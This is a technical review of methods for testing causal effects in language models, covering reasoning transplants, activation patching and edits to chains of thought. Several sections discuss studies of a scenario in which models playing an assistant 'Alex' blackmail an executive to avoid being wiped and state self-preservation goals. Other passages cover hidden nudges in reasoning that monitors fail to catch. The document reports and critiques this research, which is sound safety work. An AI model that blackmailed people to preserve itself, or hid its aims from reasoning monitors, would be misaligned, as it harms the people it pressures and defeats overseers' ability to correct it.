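Most hints fail, which is better evidence for nudging because it shows that the model does not simply adopt the suggested answer. But it could still do so in the minority of cases where the hint succeeds, and all the transplanted chains come from those cases. Macar and colleagues concede that the chains are partly after-the-fact reasoning, since the hint encourages the model to argue for the suggested answer.

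A more direct test in the 2025 post compared the probabilities of the same tokens with and without the hint. The sentences that most increased the chance of the hinted answer tended to be those whose wording the hint had made more likely. This connects the hint to particular steps in the reasoning, which the rising curve alone cannot do. The researchers also tested whether the hint works mainly by stopping the model from correcting questionable statements. The hint did affect error correction, but they found no evidence that this explained the whole effect.

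The indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured already show that the reasoning influences the answer rather than only justifying it. For the professor hint, they also measured how much less likely the other options became. The indirect effect exceeded the direct effect more often on this measure than on how much more likely the hinted answer became. Part of the reasoning's effect may therefore come from arguments against the other options.

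Neither result shows when the model settled on its answer. To find out, researchers could cut off each hinted chain at different points, leave the hint in the prompt, and force an immediate answer. If the model already chose B nearly every time before the first sentence, the reasoning would be a justification. If its preference for B grew as it wrote, that would support nudging.

The distinction matters to people who monitor reasoning for signs of bad intentions, because a nudged chain may contain no single false statement that reveals the bias. In informal tests described in the post, a smaller model found nothing wrong with the hinted reasoning. Frontier models often accepted it too, although they could easily answer the same questions on their own.

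The post argues that hidden nudges can do only limited harm. A model can favour a sentence that serves a hidden aim only if a single forward pass is enough to determine that the sentence will help, because working this out in writing would reveal the aim. That limit weakens as models become able to solve harder problems without visible reasoning.

### Reasoning about a different situation

In the hint experiment, both prompts contained the same question, so the transplanted reasoning was about the right problem. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, transplanted reasoning between different situations. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate a small grid to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down.

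They took the prompt from one decision, A, and added reasoning from another, B, in which the model had moved in a different direction. They call this whole-chain patching, although they cut B's reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length. They then forced an immediate answer and recorded the probability of each direction.

Across 396 mismatched pairs, the direction from B had an average probability of 0.598 to 0.673, depending on the cut, compared with 0.129 to 0.165 for the direction from A. The model therefore mostly followed the transplanted reasoning, even though the prompt showed a different situation. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning made the model switch to the intended direction in only 1% of cases.

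The prompt still had some influence. At the 90% cut, the model's preferred direction matched the reasoning in 68.9% of the mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of control pairs in which the prompt and the reasoning agreed.

Transplanting B's reasoning carries over B's facts as well as its decision, because about two-thirds of the sentences the model writes before its preference settles describe the grid. If the transplanted text places the agent in a different cell, with a wall on its left, the model may be choosing a sensible move for that cell. It would then be acting on a false description of the agent's position rather than adopting B's decision.

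The text may also name the move. In half of all decisions, the model first mentioned a direction as a possible move within the first 30% of its reasoning, so the longer excerpts usually include such a mention. But a preference can form before any direction is mentioned. When the model reasoned about its own situation, the probability of its eventual move rose from 0.35 to 0.92 before the first mention.

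gpt-oss-20b also often favours a move to the right before it has written anything. The average initial probability of the move it eventually made was 0.66 for moves to the right and 0.14 for moves up or down. This matters most at the 10% cut, where the transplanted text is short. To calculate a pure indirect effect, Okcu and colleagues would need to subtract the probability of B's direction given A's prompt and A's own reasoning. The probabilities reported above do not have this baseline subtracted, so they may overstate what the text contributes.

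### Whether the text already contains the answer

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models reasoning that three stronger models had written for the same problems. They divided each chain into ten parts and added one part at a time. At each stage, they compared the weaker model's answer when it had to respond immediately with its answer when it could continue reasoning first. A forced answer shows what the model can get from the text immediately, while a continuation also shows whether the text helps it reason further.

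With the complete chain, the weaker models nearly matched the stronger ones. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, the average gap in accuracy was 0.17 percentage points, although one of the weaker models solved only about 16% of the problems on its own. This result alone does not show that the weaker models followed the reasoning, because a complete chain usually includes the answer.

When the weaker models were given partial chains for AIME problems and had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the correct number had appeared in the text. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before it appeared. The transplanted text may have contributed little to some of these early successes, because the weaker models could solve between 16% and 46% of the problems without it.

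Cheng and colleagues therefore looked separately at AIME problems that a weaker model could not solve without help but did solve before the answer appeared in the text it was given. They found 494 cases and used a language model to classify the text that had helped. In about half, the text supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to split the problem into cases. In almost all the others, it supplied intermediate results. The labels are rough, since the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

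The other tasks show that an answer can also be present in part, or be unnecessary:

- In ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the answer is a table with many entries. Under forced answering, 40% of first correct answers came before the complete table had appeared. By the time the models first answered correctly, however, the text contained 83% of the entries on average. When they could continue reasoning, they needed only 38%.
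- In MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 64% of first correct forced answers came before the text stated the answer. The weaker models also differed in accuracy before they received any reasoning, so much of their success probably came from their own knowledge.

For the hint transplant, the end of the curve is the least informative part because the chain may have already stated the hinted answer by then. A rise before the chain first states that answer is better evidence that the reasoning itself has an effect.

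The same problem arises when researchers move reasoning between versions of one model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct that its developers released at successive stages of training. The first version was trained on example answers, the second also on preferences between answers, and the third also on rewards for answers that a program can check.

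Each version wrote out its reasoning for 77 addition problems with four or six digits. Dalton then gave every version the reasoning from each of the three and asked for the final answer. All three versions performed about equally well when given the same reasoning, and all were more accurate with the third version's reasoning than with the first's or second's. The last stage of training thus seems to have improved the reasoning the model writes more than its ability to use reasoning.

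In addition problems, though, the written steps produce the digits of the sum one by one. A version that only collected those digits would show the same pattern, because it would be as accurate as the reasoning it received, whatever its own ability. Dalton does not establish whether the models calculate from the text, check it or extract the answer.

### Transplants in both directions

Diffusion language models allow a transplant that is closer to an activation patch. Because they fill in masked positions over several steps instead of writing from left to right, the reasoning and the answer each have a fixed position. *The Answer Is Not the State* (Liao and Li, 2026) used three such models, Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA, on 150 multiple-choice questions that require combining several facts.

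Each model received either correct or corrupt evidence, in which a wrong name, date, place or number replaced the right one. After 24 of the 32 steps, Liao and Li replaced the reasoning with reasoning from a run on the same question with the other kind of evidence. They then masked the answer and let the model fill it in again. Everything else stayed the same, and the models always chose the most probable token, so sampling added no variation.

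They made the swap in both directions, which gives all four outcomes needed to separate the effects. The table shows average accuracy.

| Evidence in the prompt | Reasoning from corrupt evidence | Reasoning from correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | 29.1% | 48.2% |
| Correct | 54.0% | 70.4% |

With corrupt evidence as the baseline, the total effect of correct evidence is 70.4 − 29.1 = 41.3 points. Changing only the reasoning gives PIE = 48.2 − 29.1 = 19.1, and changing only the evidence gives PDE = 54.0 − 29.1 = 24.9. Starting from correct evidence and changing only the reasoning back to the corrupt-evidence version gives TIE = 70.4 − 54.0 = 16.4. The interaction, TIE − PIE, is only −2.7 points, so the two estimates of the indirect effect are close. About 40% to 46% of the total effect passes through the reasoning, and the rest comes directly from the evidence.

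Liao and Li also shuffled the tokens of the transplanted reasoning to test whether the words alone were responsible. The coherent version moved accuracy towards the other run's answer by 17.8 points compared with the model's original reasoning, and by 28.3 points compared with the shuffled version. The second difference is 10.5 points larger because the models followed the evidence in front of them more closely with shuffled reasoning than with their original reasoning.

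Word order therefore matters, but shuffling does not isolate the effect of the argument. It also makes the text less fluent, as Liao and Li acknowledge, and breaks up any sentence that states the answer. A better control would remove such sentences and leave the rest of the reasoning intact.

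## Interventions the model would not have produced itself

A patch or transplant creates a mixed condition that no ordinary run produces, which is why it can separate direct from indirect effects. But the mixture can be so unusual that the rest of the network responds in ways it otherwise never would. The result is then correct for the altered run but misleading about the original. This can happen with both activations and reasoning text.

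### Four ways to replace an activation

Some papers use "activation patching" for more than copying a value from another run. Geiger and colleagues note that other researchers also use the term for ablations, which remove or overwrite an activation, and for arbitrary transformations of an activation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) counts the random noise added in causal tracing as another variant.

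These methods differ in how far they take the network from its usual states. Suppose one number inside a network is always 4 on singular sentences and 6 on plural ones, and a researcher replaces it during a run on a singular sentence:

| Replacement | New value | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Later layers never normally receive 0, and the edit also removes what all sentences share |
| Mean over many sentences | 5 | No single sentence produces 5 |
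| Noise added to the word vectors | varies | The noisy vectors correspond to no word |
| Value from a plural sentence | 6 | The rest of the network still has its singular values |

If the model fails after an activation is set to zero, it may have needed the information in that activation, or its later layers may not work with a zero there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, warns that breaking a behaviour by taking a model off its normal distribution reveals little about the circuit. A value from another run is usually the safest choice because the model produced it on at least one input.

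Combining parts of natural activations may give an activation the model would not produce itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that have two coordinates and always lie within a distance r of a centre. Measured from that centre, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the natural range because it is about 1.41r from the centre. They prove that swapping coordinates eventually produces activations outside the natural range for any shape of distribution except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common methods on language models, and each produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

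Moving an activation outside its natural range is often harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding any vector v in the null space of W (where Wv = 0) has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. An unnatural activation becomes a problem when it turns on a part of the network that is normally inactive.

### A dormant pathway

Researchers can also patch a single direction within an activation. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

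h̃ = h + ((h_source − h)·v) v

which matches the source run along v and the original run in all other directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can give the expected answer through a route the network does not normally use.

Their toy network has three hidden units, which hold (x, 0, x) when the input is x. The output is

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

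The first unit varies with the input but has no influence on the output. The second could influence the output but is zero for every input, so only the third carries the input's effect to the output. We patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden units of the two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). The patched units are therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

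The network would give this output if the input were 5, but the third unit still holds 1. The patch used the difference in the first unit to turn on the second. Patching either of these units alone would leave the output at 1.

In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains v so that the swap produces a chosen answer, to look for a direction that represents which name comes first. In the MLP of layer 8, which plays little part in the known circuit, patching along the direction DAS found removed 46.7% of the logit difference. Without the part of that direction in the null space, patching removed only 13.5%. Patching all of the MLP's hidden units increased the logit difference by 8%.

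The effect of a direction in the residual stream depended much less on its disconnected part. Patching the full direction removed 140.7% of the difference, so the model now preferred the other name, and patching without the disconnected part still removed 127.5%. The researchers therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where earlier components cannot bypass the patch. MLPs are riskier because their hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the stream, which leaves many directions with no effect on the output. DAS found an effective direction even after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

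They found similar results for facts in GPT-2 XL, and proved that each such patch is equivalent to an edit of one weight matrix, of the kind ROME makes. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them.

### Whether it is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this effect an interpretability illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the term. They argue that natural activations usually vary partly within the null space of the next layer, so a good direction can have a disconnected part too. A test that removes this part and checks whether the effect shrinks could therefore reject a correct explanation.

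Their example is the third unit of the toy network, v = (0, 0, 1), which accounts for the network's whole output. The connected part of this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The lower output depends on this vector being shorter than v. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales it to length 1, and with that rescaling the patch gives the full 5. The direction through the dormant unit also gives 5 when rescaled, so the rescaled test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this small network.

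The reply is stronger on the evidence from real models. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues take the 4.2% to mean that the search found nothing. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated a separate direction on each pair of facts, so DAS may have overfitted.

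These objections make it less likely that careful researchers would be misled, since low accuracy or a test on new examples would reveal the problem, but they do not support the claim that the MLP represents the order of the names. The two sides mostly agree about what the patch does and disagree about whether it counts as a discovery or a mistake.

For Grant and colleagues, that depends on the claim. If a researcher wants to show that a direction can control the answer, it doesn't matter whether the network normally uses it. It matters a great deal for a claim about how the network works. They also show that a dormant pathway can become active without any search for a direction. In their example, a circuit labels a vector A if the sum of three units is positive, and B otherwise:

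u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural A vectors are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B vectors are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). None of the four activates u₃. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B vector changes its label to A, but only through u₃. Adding it to the second B vector also changes the label to A, but through u₁, which a natural A vector also activates, so the labels alone don't show that the two changes happen differently.

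Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched vector back into the region between natural A vectors. The label then returns to B, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the effect. However, the resulting vector, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two natural A vectors, and the circuit labels it B. The example therefore also shows how replacing an activation with a mean can go wrong.

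### Looking for hidden pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added artificial pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test whether researchers can detect such cases. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' answers stayed the same. Switching a pathway off showed whether a successful patch had depended on it.

The distance between a patched activation and natural ones did not reliably indicate whether the patch worked in the normal way. On a task about "he" and "she", patches that succeeded through an added pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than patches that succeeded in the normal way. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also found the added pathways easily. When these pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on this task relied mainly on the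 added pathways.

A better test limits each later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches with standard methods, including DAS, failed this test. Searches in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the most obvious directions were the exception. With one such search, 49 of 154 successful patches on subject-verb agreement depended on unusual activity.

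This is reassuring about ordinary patching, but only for pathways the test can detect. The test detected 80% to 94% of the cases in which an added pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

### Text the model would not have written

Inserted text consists of real tokens, unlike a vector that matches no word, but the sequence can still be unnatural. Macar and colleagues call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the reasoning before it, and off-policy otherwise. The difference is one of degree, and researchers can measure it by the probability the model gives the new text given that reasoning.

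A sentence taken from another chain of thought is like an activation taken from another run, in that both were natural in their original context but may not be in the new one. The reasoning that Macar and colleagues moved from a prompt with a hint to one without it is an intermediate case.

The distinction matters most when an edit has no effect. It is tempting to conclude that if changing a step leaves the answer the same, the step has no causal role. That argument needs at least four premises:

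1. The edit removed the step's content. This is false if the model writes the same idea again later.
2. Nothing else supplies the same information. Another sentence or the prompt may do so, as when the models tested by Somov and colleagues could still read the program whose trace had been edited.
3. The model uses the edited text as it would use its own. It may instead continue as if the new sentence were not there, or correct it.
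4. The experiment could have detected an effect. Too few rollouts can hide a small difference, and opposite effects on different questions can cancel out.

Even if all four hold, the result applies only to one replacement at one point in the reasoning. For example, replacing a sentence with a paraphrase cannot show whether the sentence's content matters.

### Inserting doubts into a plan

Macar and colleagues tested the third premise in a scenario where a model acts as Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and will have Alex wiped at 5pm. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair. The researchers also used a whistleblowing scenario.

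They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt, ethical questions or suggestions to consider alternatives. They placed these at the five points in each chain where an earlier analysis had found the largest effects. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or taken from another model or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For the on-policy version, they sampled many next sentences from the model at each point, compared sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) to find the ones with the intended meaning, and kept those.

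Off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases reducing the rate by 100%. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

The immediate effects differed much less. The table shows how the researchers classified the text just after each insertion.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift |
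|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. Models therefore disregarded off-policy sentences more often. In the blackmail scenario, however, they changed their plan almost as often after a handwritten sentence as after a resampled one, so disregarded sentences cannot fully explain the difference in final outcomes.

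The model may return to its original plan later, or the new plan may be no better. In one published example, the researchers inserted a question they had written themselves, asking whether this was the right approach. The model's reasoning then moved from Johnson's passcode to the possibility of using the affair to get him removed. That counts as a plan shift, although it makes the outcome worse. The classification also covered only 128 characters on either side of the insertion, too few to show where the new plan led.

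### Unnatural text that works

Off-policy text can have very large effects. When Hao and colleagues inserted reasons to leave an expected name off a list, the model usually left it out. This result is based on 45,000 responses, 30,000 of them with an inserted reason.

Some of the inserted text was also highly unnatural. An extreme version declared hatred of humans in capital letters, while a milder one said that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The two Qwen models kept the expected item in 7% to 14% of responses after either version. DeepSeek-R1 kept it in 26% of responses after the extreme version and 44% after the milder one, so more unnatural text does not always have less influence.

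The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. Hao and colleagues placed an explicit instruction at the start of the reasoning, and the task had no correct answer. Macar and colleagues inserted a vague doubt into an existing plan. The extreme reason was also worded as a stronger command ("must" instead of "should"). Together, the results suggest that a sentence's effect does not depend only on how natural it is. A null result with off-policy text is therefore weak evidence that a step does not matter.

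### Whether models notice

If a model can tell that someone has inserted text, it may respond to the tampering as well as to the content. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions where the model's preference was stable, inserted text arguing for the opposite choice, and later asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

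Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own text. With the most effective prompt the researchers tried, it identified 95% of insertions in reasoning. Users cannot edit the model's real reasoning, so the researchers instead used a visible block of text marked as thinking.

Whether a model identified an insertion was largely separate from whether it rejected the insertion's conclusion. In about a quarter of the reasoning tests, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but identified the text as its own. In another 11%, it recognised the insertion but still followed it. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. A researcher therefore can't rule out a reaction to foreign text by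 asking the model afterwards whether it wrote the text.

Detection can also depend on accidental clues. In tests with longer transcripts, the software had added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason for its answer. Removing them substantially changed the detection rates.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that four open models detected changes much less reliably. When the prompt warned that someone might have changed the reasoning, accuracy was usually only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Without the warning, it was no better than guessing. This was true even of drastic edits, such as deleting the second half of the reasoning. The models were also no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's, which suggests that they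 were noticing oddities in the text rather than recognising their own writing.

When the researchers told the models the type of edit and asked where it was, the models located only a few percent of deleted or paraphrased steps on one set of exam questions, but 42.5% to 89.5% of inserted steps that were irrelevant to the problem. Handwritten insertions that don't fit the context may therefore be among the easiest edits to notice.

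### How a model compares text with its plan

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) used activation patching to study how such a judgement arises. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, but began the answer for it with "Haggis is". The model then had to say whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. It usually recognised the insertion.

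The researchers then replaced the keys and values cached at the user's question with those from a question that asked specifically about haggis. The text stayed the same, but the model now classified the opening as its own. They ran this test in five subject areas where insertion reliably triggered detection. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap, and it fell to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas where they tried the reverse swap, the model classified an answer it had generated without any inserted text as not its own.

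The swap worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model therefore seems to store an intended topic at the user's question and compare it with the answer only when asked. The replacement topic comes from a real run on a similar question, so it is fairly natural, though the cache no longer matches the text.

Off-policy text also affects a model even when the model is not asked about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, which is high when a model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it strongly favours one. Entropy was three to four times as high when models continued off-policy text as when they continued their own. An inserted sentence, whatever it means, can therefore make the rest of the reasoning more variable.

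### What resampling selects

Resampled sentences avoid much of this problem, but choosing them by meaning can make it hard to tell which property of a sentence changed the outcome. The preceding text determines the model's state, so the comparison has no hidden common cause. If two runs share that text and differ only in the next sentence, any average difference in outcomes is an effect of that sentence, though not necessarily of its meaning.

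Suppose a researcher wants to test the effect of ethical doubt. A sentence resampled from the model might be "Threatening Kyle would be wrong, so I should contact the board instead", which expresses doubt but also makes a decision. A handwritten "But is this ethical?" only raises the question. If the resampled sentence has the larger effect, the cause may be the decision rather than the natural wording. Macar and colleagues' published examples are mostly short and general for all types of insertion, so this probably does not explain the entire difference, but an embedding filter does not rule it out.

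Resampling also depends on what the model is likely to write, so even a large batch of samples may contain no suitable sentence at a point where the model almost never raises an ethical concern. The method therefore works best where the model was already close to raising the concern, and its decision may be easier to change there. Handwritten sentences can be inserted anywhere, including points where the model has firmly committed to a plan. A fairer comparison would insert both kinds of sentence at the same points, match them for length and content, and include neutral resampled sentences as a control.

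## Reasoning steps that return after removal

An edit to a chain of thought may leave the answer unchanged because the model later restores a deleted idea or corrects an inserted mistake. Backup heads cause a similar problem in activation patching. In text, however, researchers can see the idea return and count how often this happens.

### Plans, doubts and calculations

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning. They used the same 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as in the hint transplant, and ten difficult maths questions that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time. For each question, they chose one chain that reached the right answer and one that did not. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

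A simple way to score a sentence is to make the model answer immediately before it and again immediately after it, then compare the answers. By this measure, calculations had the largest effect. But a calculation may only carry out a plan the model adopted much earlier. The model cannot yet give the answer right after stating the plan, so the plan appears not to matter.

The team therefore let the model continue from each position, generating 100 rollouts with the sentence kept and 100 with it resampled. Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, now had larger effects than calculations or recalled facts.

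In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first works towards an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary rather than 0110. In sentence 13 the model starts to convert the number to decimal, and the share of rollouts with the correct answer rises sharply. Forced answers don't show this rise because the model has not done the conversion yet.

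The other two measures use attention. Some attention heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The 16 most concentrated heads tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for random heads. They attended most to sentences about planning, uncertainty and checking, and little to calculations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied this measure to a 7-billion-parameter model and also found that many of the influential sentences were about planning or self-reflection.

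Because a model may attend to a sentence without using it, Bogdan and colleagues ran a causal test. They blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. The later text stays fixed, so this estimates a direct effect, whereas resampling measures the total effect. The correlation with the resampling results was only 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Direct and total effects are expected to differ somewhat, but a sentence that ranks high on one measure can easily rank low on the other. Bogdan and colleagues add that a sentence's position affects its receiver-head score, and that blocking attention puts the model in an unusual state.

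In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) also keep the later text fixed, but they delete the sentence and measure how much less probable the later sentences become. This needs only about one forward pass per sentence, far fewer than resampling. On school maths problems, their scores matched the model's behaviour 15% to 30% better than the attention-blocking scores did. With the text fixed, though, two statements of the same idea can each seem unimportant, like components in an OR gate. A variant also deletes pairs of sentences, but its linear model has no interaction term for the pair.

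### Three scores for one sentence

*Thought Anchors* did not formally examine error correction. Macar and colleagues later added two measures that take it into account.

Let Sᵢ be the original sentence and Tᵢ the one the model writes in its place. A is the final answer when the model continues from Sᵢ, and A′ is the answer when it continues from Tᵢ. The sign ≉ means that two sentences differ in meaning, which the researchers judge by whether the similarity of their embeddings is below the median. Counterfactual importance is

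importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where the KL divergence between two distributions p and q is

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

summed over the possible answers a. It is zero if the distributions are the same, and it does not show which answer the sentence favoured. The condition on Tᵢ excludes rollouts in which the model immediately writes the same thing again, but not those in which the idea returns later.

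Resilience measures how persistently the idea returns:

1. Resample the reasoning from the sentence's position.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, add one to the score and resample again from that point.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears, or after a maximum number of rounds.

The stricter score, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance, counts only rollouts in which the idea never reappears:

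importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Suppose a model has to add the odd numbers from 1 to 99 and writes:

1. There are 50 odd numbers.
2. I can pair the smallest with the largest, and each pair adds up to 100.
3. That makes 25 pairs.
4. The sum is 2,500.

In this invented example, the model is correct in 90% of rollouts that keep sentence 2. The researcher resamples the sentence 100 times. In 20 rollouts the model immediately suggests pairing again, so the researcher discards them. In 60 it starts differently but returns to pairing later, and 54 of these are correct. In the other 20 it never mentions pairing, and 6 are correct.

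Counterfactual importance uses the last two groups together. Their accuracy is 60/80 = 75%, so, counting all wrong answers as one outcome, the score is

0.75 log(0.75/0.90) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.10) ≈ 0.09

The stricter score uses only the last group, whose accuracy is 30%:

0.30 log(0.30/0.90) + 0.70 log(0.70/0.10) ≈ 1.03

To measure resilience, the researcher follows one rollout. The model begins adding the numbers one by one, then writes "I could pair 1 with 99", which makes the score 1. The researcher resamples from that point, and the model suggests pairing the ends of the list, which makes the score 2. In the third round the model never returns to the idea, so the final score is 2. Another series of rollouts might give a different score, so the researcher would average over several.

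### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to their blackmail scenario, in which the AI assistant Alex is about to be wiped. They tested four reasoning models. From each, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation.

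Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience in every model and disappeared after about one to four interventions. Their stricter importance score was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were two outcomes, each about equally likely, a score of 0.002 would correspond to a change of about 3 percentage points, while sampling error alone would give an average score of about 0.01 with 100 rollouts on each side. The reported effects are therefore hard to distinguish from zero. The scores may be so low because the outcome was already nearly certain at many of these points, leaving little room for any sentence to change it.

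Planning sentences, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair, scored higher on the stricter measure, although ordinary counterfactual importance had differed little between the categories. In a separate test, inserting self-preservation sentences had almost no effect on the blackmail rate, whether the researchers resampled the sentences or took them from elsewhere.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements are rationalisations and do not drive the decision. They call the result a null finding and say it is not definitive evidence about whether current models act to preserve themselves, because a model's internal states may differ from what it writes. They still consider the finding informative, since a model working through a complex situation often has to write down its goals and conclusions to use them in later steps. They also acknowledge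 that most of their experiments depend on specific prompts.

After a sentence about survival is removed, the prompt still tells the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the emails still show that the wipe is minutes away. The planning sentences can also express the same motive, as in the paper's example of a plan to expose the affair unless the executive cancels the wipe. The experiment therefore tests whether stating the motive matters, which is a narrower question than whether the model has it.

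### Selecting rollouts by what happens later

The stricter score keeps only rollouts in which an idea never returns, so it selects on something that happens after the intervention. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* why this is a problem even in a randomised trial. Their example is a civics class that aims to raise voter turnout. Suppose researchers compare students who have little interest in politics after taking the class with uninterested students who did not take it. If the class works, it will have made the more persuadable students interested, so those left in the first group are the least likely to vote under any circumstances. The class could then appear to reduce turnout. This bias can go in either direction and be of any size.

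The same can happen with rollouts. Suppose that after a researcher removes an idea, the model reasons carefully in half of the rollouts and hastily in the other half. Careful rollouts are correct 80% of the time and hasty ones 40%. The idea has no effect, so overall accuracy is 60% with or without it. But if the idea returns in three-quarters of the careful rollouts and a quarter of the hasty ones, the rollouts where it doesn't return are mostly hasty, and their accuracy is only 50%. The stricter score would be about 0.02, roughly ten times the score for self-preservation, even though the true effect is zero.

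Ordinary counterfactual importance largely avoids this problem because it selects rollouts by the replacement sentence, which is the intervention itself, and the rollouts are identical before that sentence.

The objection weakens the finding about plans more than the finding about self-preservation. Self-preservation statements are easy to remove, so fewer rollouts have to be excluded, while plans return more often. A model also rarely commits blackmail without first writing that it intends to, so selecting rollouts that never mention the plan comes close to selecting rollouts without blackmail. Part of the high score for planning may reflect this overlap.

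A better comparison would keep every rollout. Whenever the idea returned, the researcher would resample that sentence until the model wrote something else, then let it continue. This would measure the effect of preventing the model from stating the idea, which is a clearly defined intervention. The resilience procedure is similar, since it resumes from the point where the idea returns. But the stricter score still leaves out cases where the idea persists until the last permitted round, which are the cases where the idea is hardest to remove.

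### Recovering from damaged reasoning

In two 2026 studies, researchers damaged chains of thought instead of removing an idea from them. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They interrupted each model's own reasoning at five points and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. They sampled eight continuations and counted the model as robust if at least five gave the correct answer.

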